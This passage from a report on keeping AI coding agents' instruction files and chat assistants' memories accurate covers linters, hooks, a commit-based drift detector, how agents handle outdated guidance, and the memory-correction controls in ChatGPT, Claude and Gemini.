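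It isn't always clear whether an instruction describes the code or sets a rule. Anthropic's example of a well-written instruction, "API handlers live in src/api/handlers/", describes a directory layout, but a developer may also mean that new handlers should go there, and an agent can't be sure of that from the existing files alone. How much work an agent would need to find a fact, and what would happen if it got the fact wrong, are better tests of whether to keep the fact in the file than whether the agent could find it at all. Test commands are worth keeping by this standard, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 used as many tool calls to work out a missing command as to recover from an outdated one.

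Large projects may need more documentation than this advice suggests. *Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes a multiplayer simulation of about 108,000 lines, with roughly 26,000 lines of guidance for agents. One document explains that the program saves some data permanently and keeps other data only until the next level. An agent that confused the two could make a temporary bonus permanent or lose a player's gold. It could work out the difference from the code, but it would have to read many files and might miss the reason for the division. The document came up in 74 sessions over four weeks, and Vasilopoulos reports no bugs in saving during that time. This is encouraging, although he had no comparison without the document.

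### Rules that software can enforce

A linter checks code against a list of rules, and a formatter rewrites code into a fixed layout. Both work the same way every time, whereas the agents in McMillan's experiment followed a simple instruction only some of the time.

Enforcement also makes a rule better evidence of what the team wants. Suppose the inventory team switches to `logging` and sets its linter to reject `print()`. The linter lists every remaining `print()` call, and the team has to convert each one or record an exception. If the team later changes its mind, the linter will reject new `print()` calls until somebody changes the rule, whereas a line in AGENTS.md can stay wrong for a year without anyone having to deal with it. An agent that finds an active linter rule can therefore be fairly confident that it still applies.

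When a formatting rule is in both the formatter's settings and AGENTS.md, a team can change one copy and forget the other. For example, it might raise the maximum line length from 80 to 100 characters in the settings but leave 80 in AGENTS.md. It is safer to keep the rule in the settings and use AGENTS.md to name the command that checks formatting.

A hook can enforce rules about when to do something. For example, a hook that runs the tests before each commit doesn't rely on the agent remembering an instruction. The hook can still contain an outdated command, but if the team sets it to block the commit when the command fails, somebody will soon notice.

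But software can't enforce most of what people want. A linter can find `print()`, but it can't check whether a message is clear to a shop assistant or an explanation is in plain English. Enforced rules also leave less room for sensible exceptions. If a developer needs one temporary `print()` call to find a bug, an agent can allow it, but a strict linter will reject it until she marks it as exempt.

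### A detector that compares commits with documents

Most of the guidance in Vasilopoulos's project is in 34 documents, each covering one part of the program, and 19 files that describe specialised agents. Agents retrieve the documents as needed. A separate index lists which source files belong to which part of the program.

His drift detector uses that index. At the start of a session, a hook runs a short Python program that checks recent commits. If a commit changed source files in one part of the codebase and nobody updated the matching document, the detector adds a warning to the agent's context that the document may be out of date.

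Vasilopoulos calls outdated documents the main way his system failed. In one case, a document about combat still referred to old fields for the characters' attributes, such as strength, after the project had moved to a system that computed those values. An agent that relied on the document connected the damage calculations to the old fields. The code looked correct, and the mistake appeared only in testing. He found it in the same session but had to diagnose it himself. Something similar happened at least once more.

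A checker that searches for missing names, like the one Treude and Baltes used, might not have caught this. The agent could still connect its code to the old fields, so they evidently hadn't disappeared. A detector that looks at changes would have warned about the combat document if the index listed the files that changed. Vasilopoulos doesn't say whether his detector existed at the time or how often its warnings were correct.

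The detector may raise many false alarms because it doesn't compare what the document says with what the code does. Suppose 40 commits change the inventory program's stock code without touching its document, and only two of them make the document wrong. A detector that warned about all 40 would be right 5 percent of the time, and developers would soon learn to ignore it. It can also miss real problems. If a commit changes the code and only corrects a spelling mistake in the document, the detector counts the document as updated and gives no warning. Nor can it warn about code that no document covers, such as the system for dropping items in Vasilopoulos's game, which had no document until he went looking for one. He suggests extending the detector to check whether changed code contradicts the text.

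The evidence comes from one developer with a background in chemistry, who worked part-time on one project for 70 days. He spent one to two hours a week on maintenance, including about five minutes whenever a session affected a document and a longer review every two weeks. He wrote both the documents and the code by directing Claude Code, so he knew about every change. In a team, the person who changes the code may not know that a document about it exists. A warning might be more useful there, but nobody has tested that.

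### Report, propose or edit?

An agent that finds a line that seems wrong can mention it, suggest new wording, or change the file. When it can't tell which side is right, it should normally just report the mismatch, because an edit would hide the question from the only people who can answer it. If AGENTS.md requires `print()` and every module the agent reads uses `logging`, its final reply might include, "AGENTS.md specifies print(), but all six modules I read use logging. Which is current?"

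When the correct text is clear, the agent can propose it. An agent that found pyflow's moved tests, for example, had the information needed to correct the documented command. Yet none of the agents in the experiment by Mehtiyev and colleagues suggested the correction. The agent had cited the instruction file beforehand in only 2 of the 133 runs that used an outdated path, so a developer reading the transcript would have had trouble tracing the mistake to that file. If time is short, the researchers suggest checking the commands that most tasks use first, because errors in those waste the most effort.

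The agent should edit the file itself when the user asks, or when its own work makes a line false. If a developer asks it to move the tests, it should also update the test command in the file. The agent knows the old and new locations at that moment, and a reviewer sees the two changes together. Most of the corrections that Ghimire and Damian found happened this way.

Claude Code's audit command, `/doctor prompt-audit`, looks for contradictions, instructions written for older models, and missing files and commands. It proposes edits, and Anthropic says it changes nothing until the user asks. This precaution is sensible because such searches produce many false alarms, as the catalogue's figures for contradictions show.

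Human review isn't a very strong safeguard either. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* found 383 pull requests that had changed the 100 instruction files. Only 17 of the pull requests included substantive discussion of the files, and only two included discussion of a problem with how the file was written. Reviewers may have read the other changes and had nothing to add. But a proposed edit to AGENTS.md probably gets less attention than a change to the program, even though it could affect every later session.

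### When an agent rewrites its own guidance

An agent that writes its own guidance can make a mistake permanent. Suppose it adds a temporary `print()` call to find a bug, and later saves the note "This project reports warnings with print()". In the next session it loads the note and writes two more warnings that way. By the third session, the code matches the note and the convention looks well established, although nobody chose it. Xu and Wu's results suggest that the agent would follow such a line most of the time if it arrived as an instruction. How often agents create false conventions is unknown.

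Rewriting a record can also remove the evidence needed to find a mistake in it. When Claude Code's auto memory index nears its size limit, the harness prompts the agent to shorten entries and to merge or drop stale ones. "We use logging in the stock module" might become "use logging", which omits the module and so applies to far more code. Vasilopoulos cites research by others finding that repeated rewriting tends to make detailed guidance short and generic.

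*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends keeping an append-only original record and a separate set of notes derived from it, each identifying its source. If a note turns out to be wrong, the system can rebuild it from the record, which would be impossible if it had overwritten its only copy. The version history of a shared AGENTS.md provides a similar record, showing who changed a line and when. Auto memory is normally stored outside the repository and has no such history, so the agent would have to save the user's words to show what a note was based on.

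### How users can correct an assistant's memory

Usually only the user knows whether a memory in a chat assistant is right. The table shows what users can do about a wrong memory, according to two technology news sites and the makers of the three large assistants.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| See memories | A summary in the settings, or a list of saved memories | A list of topics in the settings | Saved information and a memory summary |
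| Correct them | Type a correction into the summary, or say it in a chat | Edit the topic, or say it in a chat | Say it in a chat |
| Delete them | Delete the memory and every source that contains it | Delete a topic, or reset everything | Delete past chats in the activity page |
| Switch memory off | In the memory settings | Pause it and keep the memories, or reset it | Turn off the use of past chats |
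| Find the source | Some sources may appear under a reply | Links to past chats it refers to | Ask whether it used past chats |

The details for Gemini are less settled. Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* explains that Gemini uses past chats by default and tells users where to turn this off. Google's *Make the switch* renames the feature "memory", so the labels in the app may have changed. Google also lists a help page for viewing and managing a memory summary. Android Authority found an unfinished "Personal snapshot" button in the app, which sends Gemini the question "What do you know about me?" and leaves the user to correct the answer.

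9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026) suggests asking Gemini whether it used information from past chats. This is easy, but the model's answer may be incomplete or wrong. A list that the software produces at least shows what it stored or retrieved.

A date would help the user judge an old entry, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises in its help pages to show one for each memory. OpenAI mentions sorting and version history for saved memories on some plans. Without a date, a user who finds "cycles to work every day" can't tell whether the assistant saved it last week or two years ago. She probably knows whether she still cycles, but to judge "prefers short answers", she may need to know what she was asking for at the time.

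If a user deletes a conversation, Claude keeps the memories it created from it unless she deletes those too. ChatGPT's saved memories also outlast the chats they came from. Claude's earlier design removed deleted conversations from its summary. Keeping the memories makes sense if she is only tidying her chat list, but she can no longer trace them to anything she said.

Deleting a memory doesn't always remove the information either. OpenAI advises users who want to remove information completely to delete the memory, the original chat, and any files or connected apps that contain it. Otherwise, ChatGPT could infer again from an old chat that the user cycles. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to the information less often but doesn't delete the source. When a habit has changed, a correction such as "I take the bus now" is probably better than deletion, because it gives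 the assistant newer evidence to weigh against the old chat.

### Do users check their memories?

No one seems to have published a count of how many users open these settings or how often they correct what they find. The nearest studies are about what people want and understand. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), participants complained of inaccurate memories and wanted to view and edit individual ones. Some also wanted memories to expire after a set time, or wanted to limit certain memories to certain tasks. One believed that users couldn't modify memories. People who say they want such controls may still not use them regularly.

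*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* both found that ChatGPT saves nearly all its memories without being asked, so users would have a lot to check. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* contrasts this with OpenAI's statement, in an earlier version of its help page, that users are "in control of what ChatGPT remembers". The statement can still be true in a narrow sense, since users can delete the memories they find, but they have no particular reason to look for facts they never asked ChatGPT to save.

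*What should AI forget?* (2026) reports that people often don't fully understand what an assistant remembers or how this affects its answers. It argues that existing controls leave users to fix memories one at a time, and that designers should first decide what an assistant shouldn't keep. For accuracy, this would mean not saving a guess from a single conversation as a general preference. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) instead proposes rules to stop companies from burying the controls in a settings menu. Easier access would only help users who already suspect a mistake.

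An assistant could get more memories corrected by showing them when they matter. If it writes "I've assumed you still cycle to work" above a commute plan, the user can correct the memory without opening settings. Automatic methods such as CUPMEM can retire some outdated memories without the user's help, but they also make mistakes.
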